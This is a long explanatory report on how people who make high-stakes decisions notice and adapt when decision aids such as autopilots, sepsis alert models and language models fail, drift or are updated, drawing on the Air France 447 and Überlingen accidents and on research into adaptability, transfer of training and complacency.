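# Cognitive adaptability in people who make high-stakes decisions with AI

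## How decision aids change and fail, and what that asks of people

Cognitive adaptability is the ability to notice that a situation or a tool has changed, revise one's judgement, and keep performing well. It matters a good deal in work where mistakes can kill people and software does part of the analysis. Nurses respond to alerts from software that estimates which patients are getting worse, radiologists read scans that a program has already marked, and air-defence crews use a computer's identification of approaching objects. Each of these systems is a decision aid, meaning any automated system, AI or older, that alerts, diagnoses or recommends while a person decides. An autopilot also carries out the action, but its crew still has to judge when to take over, so much of what researchers know about decision aids comes from cockpits.

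Most decision aids are right most of the time, because people would not keep using them otherwise. An aid can fail by stopping altogether or by continuing to run while giving wrong answers. Two well-documented cases show how different these failures can look to the people involved.

### An airliner and a hospital

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 UTC, while the plane was cruising at 35,000 feet and the captain was on his rest break. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became false, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when the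 wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

Eleven seconds later the co-pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds", which was correct. The other co-pilot was already pulling the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet and slowed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. At 2 h 10 min 51 the stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The captain returned at about the moment the warning stopped. It stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the angle measurements the warning depends on. When the pilot flying did push the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection,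 and everyone on board died.

BEA, which does not assign blame, concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

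The hospital case unfolded over weeks. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, so many American hospitals run software that scans patient records and raises an alert when the pattern looks suspicious. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, and switched off its alerts in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, explains why. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The model raised spurious alerts, so the hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, took it out of use.

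*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day; three weeks after it, 21% did. The daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Some of the extra alerts may well have been right. The nurses who had complained were reacting to the number of alerts, which is a rough guide to error but was enough here to prompt action.

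### Four kinds of change, and whether the user gets a signal

A decision aid in use can change or fail in at least four ways: it can suddenly become unavailable, make a single confident error, drift gradually, or receive an update that changes which cases it gets wrong. The main difference for users is what they can observe in each case.

The sudden loss of a decision aid usually comes with a signal, often several. The crew of flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but no display showed this clearly, and the pilots had to work it out from a series of messages. A loss can also go unnoticed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little, cites the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the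 crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

A single confident error occurs when an aid in normal working order gets one case wrong and presents the wrong answer just as it would a right one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, which happened in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts, but those alerts were about keeping hands on the wheel. The sign that the system had missed something was the trailer itself, in plain view through the windscreen. When such an error follows a long run of correct performance, it is a first failure, and the person who meets it has had little reason to expect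 it.

Gradual drift happens when the aid stays the same but the conditions around it change. Finlayson and colleagues use the term dataset shift for the resulting mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Most of their examples are ordinary. Models that predict heart disease began to misjudge the risk after statins came into wide use, and a city hospital's patients change when it buys rural practices. Such drift shows up only as a pattern across many cases, and any one doctor sees a fraction of them. Michigan was a fast and easily noticed instance. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 23% in four weeks, and each extra alert reached someone on shift. If the model had instead drifted toward missing patients who did have sepsis, the nurses would have had much less to report.

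Update notices seldom cover what users most need to know. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software over the air to add alerts and controls meant to keep drivers attentive. Drivers got no training, only a written summary they could skip, and Kahn and colleagues note that users' own videos suggest the instructions were easy to ignore. In hospitals there may be no notice at all. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to the record system can change how it defines a variable internally, so that a prediction model receives different inputs and returns wrong predictions even though nobody has changed the model.

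An update can do harm even when it makes the aid more accurate. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, all from patients with metal implants. A radiologist who has learned this reads those patients' scans herself and catches the errors. After an update, the program gets only 30 wrong, but these are from patients without implants, whose scans she doesn't check. Although the program makes fewer errors, 30 now get through, where none did before. Drift and updates both produce reliability shifts, this report's term for lasting changes in how often, or on which cases, an aid is right.

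### Reliance, calibration and the errors that follow

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the aid's advice. A doctor who orders antibiotics because the sepsis alert went off has relied on the alert. Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which they define as an attitude, the expectation that the aid will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there isn't time to engage it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't replace observing what people do.

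Calibration is the match between a person's confidence, in the aid or in themselves, and actual accuracy. A nurse who expects an alert to be right nine times in ten is poorly calibrated if it is right only six times in ten. Lee and See add specificity, which matters even more when aids change. Trust has high functional specificity if it differs between the parts of a system according to what each can do, and high temporal specificity if it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Someone whose trust reflects only the long-run average may be well calibrated for years and then badly wrong on the day something changes. The A330's crew needed both kinds of specificity at once, because the airspeed readings were false for a time, yet BEA found that the wing's angle to the air had passed the threshold whenever the stall warning sounded.

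Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A control-room operator is complacent if they stop comparing a computed flow rate with the gauge beside it even though the computed figure goes wrong every week. If the figure had never been wrong in ten years, skipping the comparison might be a sensible use of time. So a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because we also have to know how much checking would have been reasonable.

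Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kahn and colleagues use the term for over-reliance in general, but one of their examples fits the narrower definition well. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 people who ran its branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence of the fault.

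This can lead to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the detection software did not mark. A commission error is following wrong advice, which may have happened on Flight 447. The plane's flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that show which way to steer, disappeared when the autopilot disconnected and later returned, sometimes with nose-up commands. BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the pilot flying. The procedure for unreliable airspeed includes turning the flight director off for this reason.

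Both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). The review traces both problems largely to how people divide their attention. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

### Noticing, revising, deciding

When a decision aid changes, the person using it has to notice the change, adjust how much they rely on the aid, and decide without it when it can no longer help. A person can succeed at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

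The crew of flight 447 noticed the loss of airspeed within seconds. BEA could only infer what the pilots were thinking, but it suggests that two brief stall warnings right after the disconnection may have led them to doubt the long one that followed. If so, they did revise their reliance, but by losing trust in the stall warning when they needed it. Deciding without the aid then meant flying by hand at high altitude, for which the co-pilots had no specific training. Their failure to control the flight path in the first minute made the situation harder to understand, and the confusion made control harder still. BEA concluded more generally that procedures that count on the crew depend on pilots first steadying the aircraft and then quickly diagnosing the fault, and that a moment of profound incomprehension can remove both abilities together.

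At Michigan, different people carried out the steps. Nurses noticed the problem, a committee revised the hospital's reliance on the alerts by switching them off, and the staff went back to recognising sepsis without them. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues measured how well the staff did this. The hospital had advantages over a cockpit crew because it had weeks to act and many observers who could compare notes.

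Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to watch for disagreement between a model's predictions and their clinical judgement, and to consider often whether their patients or practices have recently changed. Clinicians can notice such disagreement only if they form their judgement at least partly independently of the model. A clinician who no longer does so, or whose unaided skill has faded through long use of the aid, has nothing to compare with the model's predictions.

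### What is different about language models

Most of this knowledge comes from aids with a narrow job, such as warning of a stall or scoring a patient's risk of sepsis. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text on almost any subject. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, describe the difference using a standard scheme that divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and specifying the action. Generative AI automates all four at once and produces a finished product. A doctor who asks for a treatment plan may receive the findings, reasoning and prescription together, with no natural point at which she needs to do her own analysis.

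Fluency also removes a cue that something is wrong. An older instrument that lacks valid data may show a flag or a blank, as some of the A330's did. A language model will often return a complete, well-written answer whether or not there are good grounds for it, which makes a single confident error a routine hazard. The difficulty of a question also gives little help in predicting where the model will err. Difficulty is a fair guide to a human colleague's errors, since a specialist who can interpret a rare scan can be expected to copy a dose correctly. A language model may interpret the scan correctly and get the dose wrong, in the same assured prose.

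Developers often revise or replace the models behind a service, sometimes without changing the product's name, so what a user has learned about where a model fails can go out of date within months. This matters for control as well as accuracy. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of AI in military command, cites a NATO working group that listed the ability to predict a system's behaviour as one of the conditions for meaningful human control. It also describes many machine-learning systems as especially brittle when their training data do not match the setting where they are used, and calls for research that follows people and AI systems across shifts and software updates.

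It is uncertain how far the older findings apply to chatbots. Pak and colleagues single out the "lumberjack effect", the finding that the more an automated system does, the worse people tend to cope when it fails. Researchers established it with trained operators doing bounded tasks, but the typical chatbot user has no training on the system and can use it for many tasks. A physician who consults a language model falls somewhere in between, with long training in medicine but often none on the model. Pak and colleagues leave open whether the classical effects persist, grow stronger or change form under these conditions.

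## Is adaptability a trait, a general skill or part of expertise?

Researchers who study change at work use "adaptability" to mean at least four things: a stable trait, a general skill that people can practise, a product of deep knowledge in one field, or a property of the whole system of people, equipment and rules. Each meaning suggests a different way to spend money on improving adaptability. A hospital that wants its staff to cope when a sepsis model goes wrong could hire different people, train everyone to think flexibly, deepen their clinical knowledge or reorganise the ward. Evidence that one of these works does little to show whether the others would.

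An accident in air traffic control shows how hard it can be to say where adaptability was missing. On 1 July 2002 a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Dynamic performance*, Walkowiak's (2020) dissertation on air traffic controllers, describes the conditions the controller on duty was working under. He was alone because his colleague had gone to rest, which was against the rules, although management tolerated it on night shifts. Neither man knew that a delayed aircraft would also need handling. Because of radar maintenance, the controller was using a fallback system without the optical warning that would have alerted him a few minutes before the collision. Nobody heard another warning that sounded about 30 seconds before it. The passenger jet's crew also had a decision aid, an on-board collision avoidance system, but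 they followed the controller's instructions instead of its advice. The system was fairly new, and the rules for using it were incomplete and partly contradictory.

This could mean that the job requires a different kind of person or better training, or that nobody should have to do it alone at night with half the equipment switched off.

### Four meanings and what each recommends

Ployhart and Bliese (2006) set out the trait view in their I-ADAPT theory. They define adaptability as the abilities, skills, temperament and motivation that make a person able and willing to change when their tasks, colleagues or surroundings do. A controller brings a certain amount of it to every shift. Walkowiak therefore distinguishes it from adaptive performance, which is the behaviour itself, or how well a person does a task after it has changed compared with before. Someone with a high level of the trait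 can still perform badly on a given night.

An employer who accepts the trait view should test applicants and hire those who score high, but this makes sense only if scores are stable over time. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, pooled 205 longitudinal studies of mental ability and estimated that 20-year-olds' scores on two tests taken five years apart correlate at about 0.76, which means people roughly keep their place in the ranking. Stability stays high into late adulthood. These findings don't establish that adaptability is also stable. Walkowiak adds that when performance itself changes over time, a trait that predicts it at first may stop doing so, so a single test at hiring may not predict performance decades later.

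Other psychologists look for a thinking skill that applies to any task, usually called cognitive flexibility. *Assessment of Cognitive Flexibility and Creativity* links it to three processes: switching from one mental set to another, monitoring oneself, and applying what one has learned to new problems. The same work contrasts it with what intelligence tests measure, since those tests keep to one consistent, well-defined kind of task. Metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, is another candidate. Stasielowicz (2024), in *The importance of change communication and state motivation when adapting to changes*, cites studies in which people who planned, kept track of their goals and evaluated their progress adapted better. If such a general skill exists and improves with practice, employers could train people once, and the training should help with whatever changes next,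 including future AI models.

Hatano and Inagaki (1986), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, treated adaptability as part of expertise in a particular field. They contrasted routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, with adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and can therefore modify them or invent new ones for cases that routine procedures do not cover. A review by Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, summarised in *Professionals’ adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in educational and workplace settings*, concluded that the two kinds of expert have about the same amount of knowledge but differ in how they organise it and in how abstract it is.

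The radiologist whose program misreads scans of patients with metal implants could learn this as a rule that applies only to implants. If she understands that metal leaves streaks across a CT image, she will also be wary of the program when it reads the head scan of a patient with a lot of dental fillings. In *Adaptive skill as the conditio sine qua non of expertise*, Ward, Gore and colleagues (2018) go further than Hatano and Inagaki and argue that adaptive skill is what makes someone an expert. On either view, the advice to employers is to give people varied and difficult cases in their own field, with time to work out why things happened as they did.

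David Woods, an American researcher on safety in complex systems, treats adaptability as a property of a whole system. In *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018), he observes that every person, team or machine can handle only a limited range of demands, and that surprises will eventually push each of them to its limit. The outcome then depends on whether the system can extend its capacity, for instance because colleagues notice the strain early and take over some of the work. The Überlingen controller had no colleague at the next desk, and even an ordinary controller might have managed with a second person there.

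Walkowiak gives another reason to look at the job as well as the person. She cites work by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) suggesting that controllers find it much harder to detect conflicts in heavy traffic when they only monitor the aircraft than when they direct them. European plans for air traffic management would give computers more of the controller's active work but still expect the controller to step in when the system fails, so the same people would find it harder to adapt.

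These views overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Ployhart and Bliese include skill in their definition of adaptability, and a hospital can both hire carefully and put two people on the night shift. Supporters disagree about which factor matters most, and experiments can settle at least some of that disagreement.

First, though, "adapting" covers a wide range of behaviour. Pulakos and colleagues (2000) analysed more than 1,000 incidents from 21 jobs in which someone had to adapt, and sorted them into eight dimensions of adaptive performance:

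- solving problems creatively
- dealing with uncertain or unpredictable work situations
- learning new tasks, technologies and procedures
- adapting to other people
- adapting to other cultures
- adapting physically, for example to noise
- handling work stress
- handling emergencies and crises

A nurse who suspects that an alert has become unreliable needs the second and third of these, and on a difficult night the last two, but not the ability to get on with foreign clients. *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance* (Stasielowicz, 2024) reports that later researchers shortened the list, in one case to two dimensions, social and task-oriented, which fitted the data better than a larger number did. Cognitive adaptability is almost entirely task-oriented. Someone who gets on well with new colleagues but is slow to notice that a computer has gone wrong could therefore have a high overall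 adaptability score.

### The task-change experiment

Researchers usually study adaptation in the laboratory by letting people learn a task, changing its rules without telling them, and continuing to score their performance. LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000), in *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, had 73 undergraduates make decisions on 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for a correct decision changed after problems 25 and 50. Other researchers have used radar simulations, video games and tasks in which people make presentation slides.

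Participants repeat the task before the rules change so that they form a routine, which then causes mistakes under the new rules. This makes the experiment a fair model of a shift in a decision aid's reliability, where the screen looks the same but habits that used to work now let errors through. The model is weaker in one respect, because participants usually learn the task in a few hours, while a radiologist may have used the same program for years.

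Scores in these experiments tend to rise, drop at the change, and then climb again. A plain average of the scores after the change mixes the drop with the recovery, and a person who falls far and relearns fast can end up with the same average as one who barely falls and never improves. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, separated the two with a discontinuous growth model, a regression that allows a break in the learning curve. In its simplest form it is

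Score = b₀ + b₁·SA + b₂·TA + b₃·RA + error

SA (skill acquisition) counts blocks from the start of the task. TA (transition adaptation) is 0 before the change and 1 after it. RA (reacquisition adaptation) stays at 0 until the first block after the change and then counts up. b₀ is the person's starting performance, b₁ is how fast they learn at first, b₂ is the immediate loss when the task changes, and b₃ is how much faster or slower they learn after the change than before it. Researchers often add squared terms because learning slows as people get better.

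Suppose someone completes eight blocks of decisions, and the rules change after the fourth.

| Block | SA | TA | RA | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 56 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 63 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 70 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 77 |

This person starts at 60 and gains 5 points a block, so b₀ is 60 and b₁ is 5. At that rate they would reach 80 in block 5, but after the change they score 56, so b₂ is −24. They then gain 7 points a block instead of 5, so b₃ is +2.

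The coefficients depend on how the researcher codes SA after the change. If the SA count stops at the change and stays at 3 for the remaining blocks, the same scores give a b₂ of −19, the difference between 56 and the last actual score of 75, and a b₃ of 7, the whole rate of relearning. If the count continues, b₂ measures the loss against the score the person was on course to reach. Bliese and Lang discussed these alternatives in a 2016 article on how to code such models. Both are valid, but a reader who compares two studies needs to know which one each of them used.

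With a curve for every participant, researchers can ask what predicts its parts. For the drop, they fit a second equation,

b₂ = g₀ + g₁·ability + remainder

in which g₁ shows how the drop varies with mental ability. A positive g₁ means that abler people lose less at the change, and a negative one means that they lose more.

### Do abler people adapt worse?

Lang and Bliese found that when a complex decision-making task changed, performance dropped more among people with higher general mental ability, the opposite of what most people would expect. They found no evidence that ability was related to the speed of relearning. This doesn't show that ability makes no difference, but it is still surprising because ability predicts learning so well in other settings.

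LePine and colleagues found the opposite in their experiment. More able students made better decisions before the change, and their advantage grew after it. Personality did not predict performance before the change, but afterwards students who were more open to experience did better and more conscientious students did worse. The harm came from the dependable side of conscientiousness (order, dutifulness and deliberation) rather than from ambition or self-discipline. Hospitals and airlines have good reasons to hire dutiful people who follow procedures, but if this finding holds beyond the 73 undergraduates in the study, they may also be selecting people who are slow to abandon a rule that has stopped working.

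The scoring explains part of the conflict. LePine and colleagues compared decisions before and after the changes, which combines the initial drop in performance with the recovery, while Lang and Bliese measured the drop separately. Scoring can't explain all of it, because if abler people lose more at the change and then relearn no faster, they shouldn't end up further ahead than before. The tasks probably explain some of the difference too. LePine's students had only 25 problems before the first change, which may have been too few for anyone to build a strong routine.

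The negative result could also arise because abler people had more to lose, even if they did not adapt poorly. In a hypothetical example with two trainees, Ada's score climbs from 60 to 90 over four blocks, in steps of ten, and Ben's climbs from 55 to 70 in steps of five. Then the rules change, and in the next block Ada scores 62 and Ben 54. Ada has lost 28 points and Ben 16, so by the size of the drop she adapted much worse, although she still makes better decisions than he does. If the model measures the loss against the score each was heading for, Ada's faster learning widens the gap. She was on course for 100 and Ben for 75, so she now appears to have lost 38 points to his 21.

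Lang and Bliese's model estimates each person's starting level, learning rate and drop separately. This improves on averaging, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because a fall from 90 still isn't equivalent to a fall from 70. When a change makes the old rules worthless, everyone falls to about the level of guessing, so the people who had learned most must fall furthest. A fairer test would include beginners who learn only the new rules. If experienced participants do worse on those rules than beginners of equal ability, their old learning is interfering. If this handicap is larger among abler people, they really do adapt worse.

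One result is harder to explain by a higher starting point. *Adaptive Performance, Cognitive Ability and the Moderating Effect of Task Characteristics*, a thesis that used Lang and Bliese's model, tested several basic mental processes separately. Faster reactions and quicker perception went with better early performance and faster learning. Cognitive flexibility was linked to the transition instead, and more flexible people made more errors after the unexpected change. None of these processes predicted relearning. Perhaps flexible people drop a rule too readily and try several bad ones before they find the right one, though this is a guess. A single thesis is weak support for any general claim, but its result goes against the idea that flexibility protects people at the moment of change.

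The broader literature gives more support to the idea that cognitive ability helps people adapt. Stasielowicz's 2020 meta-analysis used 133 correlations from 47 independent samples, and the data are public in psymetadata as *Studies on the importance of cognitive ability in performance adaptation*. Stasielowicz later summarised the results: ability and adaptive performance were correlated on average, strongly enough to matter, but the correlation differed substantially depending on whether adaptation was measured by people's ratings or by scores on a changing task. This is compatible with Lang and Bliese's findings, because people with higher ability can lose more performance than others when a task changes and still perform better afterwards, which would produce a positive correlation.

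Ada's 62% is still better for patients than Ben's 54%, so a hospital that could choose would hire Ada. But the size of her drop also matters to the hospital, because it has planned around Ada being right nine times in ten. She and the people who rely on her may keep assuming this for some time after it stops being true.

Professions that already select for ability can also gain only so much from selecting for it further. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, found abundant and consistent evidence that cognitive ability predicts job performance. The research on chess players, musicians and athletes was much harder to interpret, partly because samples were small and partly because of restriction of range, which occurs when people in a group differ too little on some quality for its effects to show. Doctors and pilots have all passed demanding examinations,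 which have already screened for most of what a further ability test could detect. If ability correlates with performance at 0.30 in the population at large, the correlation falls to about 0.16 in a group whose ability scores vary half as much.

Selecting for adaptability directly would avoid this problem if employers could measure it, but questionnaires can mislead. Stasielowicz's *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance* reports an experiment in which 258 people rated their own adaptability and did a stock-pricing task that changed partway through. Those who saw more opportunities in their occupational future rated themselves as more adaptable, but there was no substantial evidence that they adapted better on the task. In his earlier meta-analysis, wanting to learn and wanting to perform well were both linked to self-reported adaptation, but neither was substantially linked to objective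 scores.

### Does training in general thinking transfer?

The general-skill view depends on transfer, which occurs when training on one task or system improves performance on another. Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new task closely resembles the old one and "far" when it doesn't. If practice with number puzzles made nurses better at noticing when a sepsis model drifts, that would be far transfer. Almost any improvement that a general course in flexible thinking produced on a ward would also be far transfer.

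Researchers have looked for far transfer for decades, most intensively in computer exercises marketed as training for memory and attention. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the studies that companies selling these exercises, and scientists who supported them, had cited as evidence. People clearly got better at the exercises, but there was less evidence that they improved on closely related tasks, and little that they improved on distant ones or in everyday thinking. Many of the studies also had weak designs. Some, for example, compared trained people with others who had done nothing, so enthusiasm and expectation could produce a difference.

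Meta-analyses usually express the effect of training as g, the difference between the trained and untrained groups in standard deviations. Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled studies of working-memory training in children and found a g of 0.46 on memory tasks like the trained ones, and 0.12 on more distant abilities such as reasoning and mathematics. The average trained child would therefore score at about the 68th percentile of untrained children on the similar tasks and the 55th on the distant ones. Effects were smaller in better-designed studies.

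There is also little evidence that training flexibility improves other skills. Kassai and colleagues (2019) studied training in children's executive functions, the control processes that include working memory, the ability to hold back an impulse, and flexibility. Training one function improved it (g = 0.44), but the effect on untrained functions was 0.11, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* (2023) reviewed the meta-analyses and concluded that training has no overall effect (far transfer) on skills unlike the one trained, and that this result hardly varies between types of training.

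Some researchers are more optimistic, and some results support them. Karbach and Kray (2009) had children, young adults and older adults practise switching between tasks for a few sessions, and reported gains on other switching tasks and even on reasoning tests. Bediou and colleagues (2018) pooled experiments with fast-paced action video games and found an effect size (g) of 0.34 on a range of cognitive tests. Hilgard and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the video-game studies and argued that selective publication had inflated the figure. Gobet and Sala explain the scattered successes elsewhere in a similar way, arguing that when there are many small experiments, some will show far transfer by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those.

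None of these studies trained nurses and then altered their sepsis model, so they don't directly refute the view that adaptability is a general skill, but they do make it unlikely. If practice at holding numbers in mind barely improves performance on a different laboratory test, there is little reason to expect it to help a nurse deal with a faulty sepsis alert.

The usual laboratory test of flexibility may also measure something other than what people need on the ward. In a task-switching test, people might judge whether a number is odd or even, then whether it is larger or smaller than five, and they slow down a little each time the task switches. Researchers call this slowing a switch cost and treat a low cost as a sign of flexibility. Schmitz and Krämer (2023), in *Task Switching*, note that earlier research found moderately lower switch costs in people with higher cognitive ability,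 so the test partly measures that ability. In the common versions of the test, a cue also tells people which task comes next, so they have to act on a change but don't have to discover it for themselves.

Metacognition may deserve separate treatment. A habit such as asking what has changed since the aid was last shown to work is closer to knowledge than to an ability strengthened by exercise, and someone who has learned it could in principle apply it to any system. The disappointing results for memory exercises don't rule this out, but they do mean that anyone who sells a course in such habits should test whether trainees can apply them to a system that wasn't covered in the course.

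### Field knowledge, and being told what changed

The poor record of far transfer indirectly supports Hatano and Inagaki. If skills transfer little beyond the material people learned them on, doctors should prepare for unusual patients by practising on unusual patients. This fits with a review by Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, who found that meeting novel situations and learning new tasks matter for adaptive expertise, whereas experience of dealing with other people and their viewpoints did not relate to it.

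Explanations based on adaptive expertise can be circular. If researchers identify adaptive experts by watching who copes with strange cases, they can't then use adaptive expertise to explain the coping. They need an independent sign they can check before a strange case arrives, such as whether a person can say why a procedure works. Ward and colleagues' stronger version is at greater risk of circularity. If only adaptable people count as experts, then experts are adaptable by definition, and a hospital can't use that definition to predict whether its senior staff will adapt.

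Medical knowledge lets a doctor see that a recommended dose is absurd and choose a better one without help. It helps much less in predicting which of an AI system's recommendations will be absurd, especially with a language model, whose errors don't follow the difficulty of the question. A radiologist can work out from the physics of X-rays why metal causes errors in her program, but nothing in her training explains why an updated version has begun to miss small fractures.

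In Jundt and Shoss's model of adaptation, people detect or anticipate a change, identify what it demands, choose and carry out a strategy, and revise it as they learn. Information from someone who already knows about the change can shorten the first two stages. Stasielowicz, who uses this model, tested this online with 300 people, who imagined that they were new bank employees in training and did a task whose important cues changed partway through. One group got no information about the change, another learned at the start that the requirements might change, and a third got the same early warning plus a message, directly after the change, that the importance of two particular cues had changed.

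The early warning alone did not substantially help. The group that received both messages lost less at the change and kept most of its advantage through the later stages. An older experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, which Stasielowicz describes, suggests that the content of the message matters. They told people choosing stocks that the market would now be another country's and that the environments could differ, but this had no substantial effect on people's strategies. Apparently it helps to tell people which cues have changed meaning, but not much to tell them only that things may be different. Stasielowicz's design can't show this conclusively, because no group received the specific message alone and that message also came at a different time from the early warning.

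Even so, the experiment fits Woods's view better than the trait view. Nobody had selected or trained the participants to be flexible, yet a well-timed sentence about the change reduced their losses. This suggests that much of the drop in performance in a task-change experiment comes from not knowing what has changed. When a supplier updates a model and knows which cases are affected, a hospital can tell its staff which cases those are. Such a warning can't help at first with gradual drift, because nobody yet knows what has changed.

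### Readiness for work with AI

Nearly all of these experiments change the task itself, but in many workplaces the change is in an AI system that shares the task. Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, asked what makes people ready for that. They searched six databases for work from 2010 to January 2026, screened 572 records and included 192 articles. Their narrative review organises and interprets the findings without pooling them into a single estimate.

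One framework divides readiness into two levels. The first covers the team competencies of communication, coordination and adaptability. The second covers "regulatory capacities", which are calibrating one's trust in the system and metacognitive awareness, or knowing how well one is thinking and deciding. In this framework, adaptability is one competency among several, and the abilities people use to judge when to adapt belong to the second level. The flight 447 crew, who may have revised their trust in the wrong direction, illustrate why this separation is useful.

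Three barriers recur in the articles: inflexible communication, too little shared understanding between person and system, and badly calibrated trust. Tremblay and colleagues consider the regulatory capacities particularly critical, but say that these "remain to be fully operationalized", meaning that researchers don't yet have a fully agreed way to measure them. For training, they favour cross-training, in which team members learn one another's roles, and co-learning, in which person and AI adjust to each other over time. They call these methods promising, but the studies differ too much in their methods to allow clear conclusions. They also want the AI to develop metacognitive and adaptive capabilities, which puts part of the burden on its designers.

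The missing measures are a problem for all four approaches. Without a test of calibrated trust, an employer can't select for it and a trainer can't show that a course has improved it. Researchers can usefully measure a doctor's calibration on one aid, but they have to measure it again after the aid is next updated.

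## Noticing that an AI system has become less reliable

People can't adjust how much they rely on a decision aid until they notice that it has changed, and even careful, well-trained people often don't notice. A long run of correct answers leads them to pay less attention to the places where an error would show. Training or better displays may help with this. But even someone who always paid attention would need to know the outcomes of dozens or hundreds of cases to tell a lasting decline from bad luck, and in many jobs people never learn those outcomes.

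### How attention drifts away from a reliable aid

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review traced complacency and automation bias to attention and described a process that builds up gradually. This could happen, for example, to a nurse whose sepsis software has been right for months.

At first she opens the patient's chart after every alert and checks the temperature, pulse and blood results herself. The software is right each time, so she learns nothing new from the chart. Her attention makes more difference to the other work that is waiting, such as a medication round or a relative on the phone, so she starts to open the chart less often or only glances at it. The software is still right, so nothing bad happens and she saves a few minutes, which makes it easier to check a little less next time. Seeing an error would lead her to check more again, but she becomes less likely to see one as she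 checks less.

None of this requires her to stop caring about her patients. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, presents a model of where people look when they have several displays to watch:

attention to a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is how much work it takes to look at it, expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is to show something new, and value is how much the information matters to the job. Months of correct advice from the AI lower expectancy but don't change value. A nurse can know that a missed case of sepsis kills and still look at the chart less, because she no longer expects to find anything there.

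Competing work makes this worse. In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had students do four tasks at once, at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. One task was to watch for a red light. The afternoon group caught 85% of the lights and the morning group 64%, but the gap appeared only when a tracking task on the same screen was difficult. People tend to treat monitoring as the least important of the four tasks, so they neglect it when the others get hard. The study didn't include a decision aid, so it supports only the part of the account about competing work.

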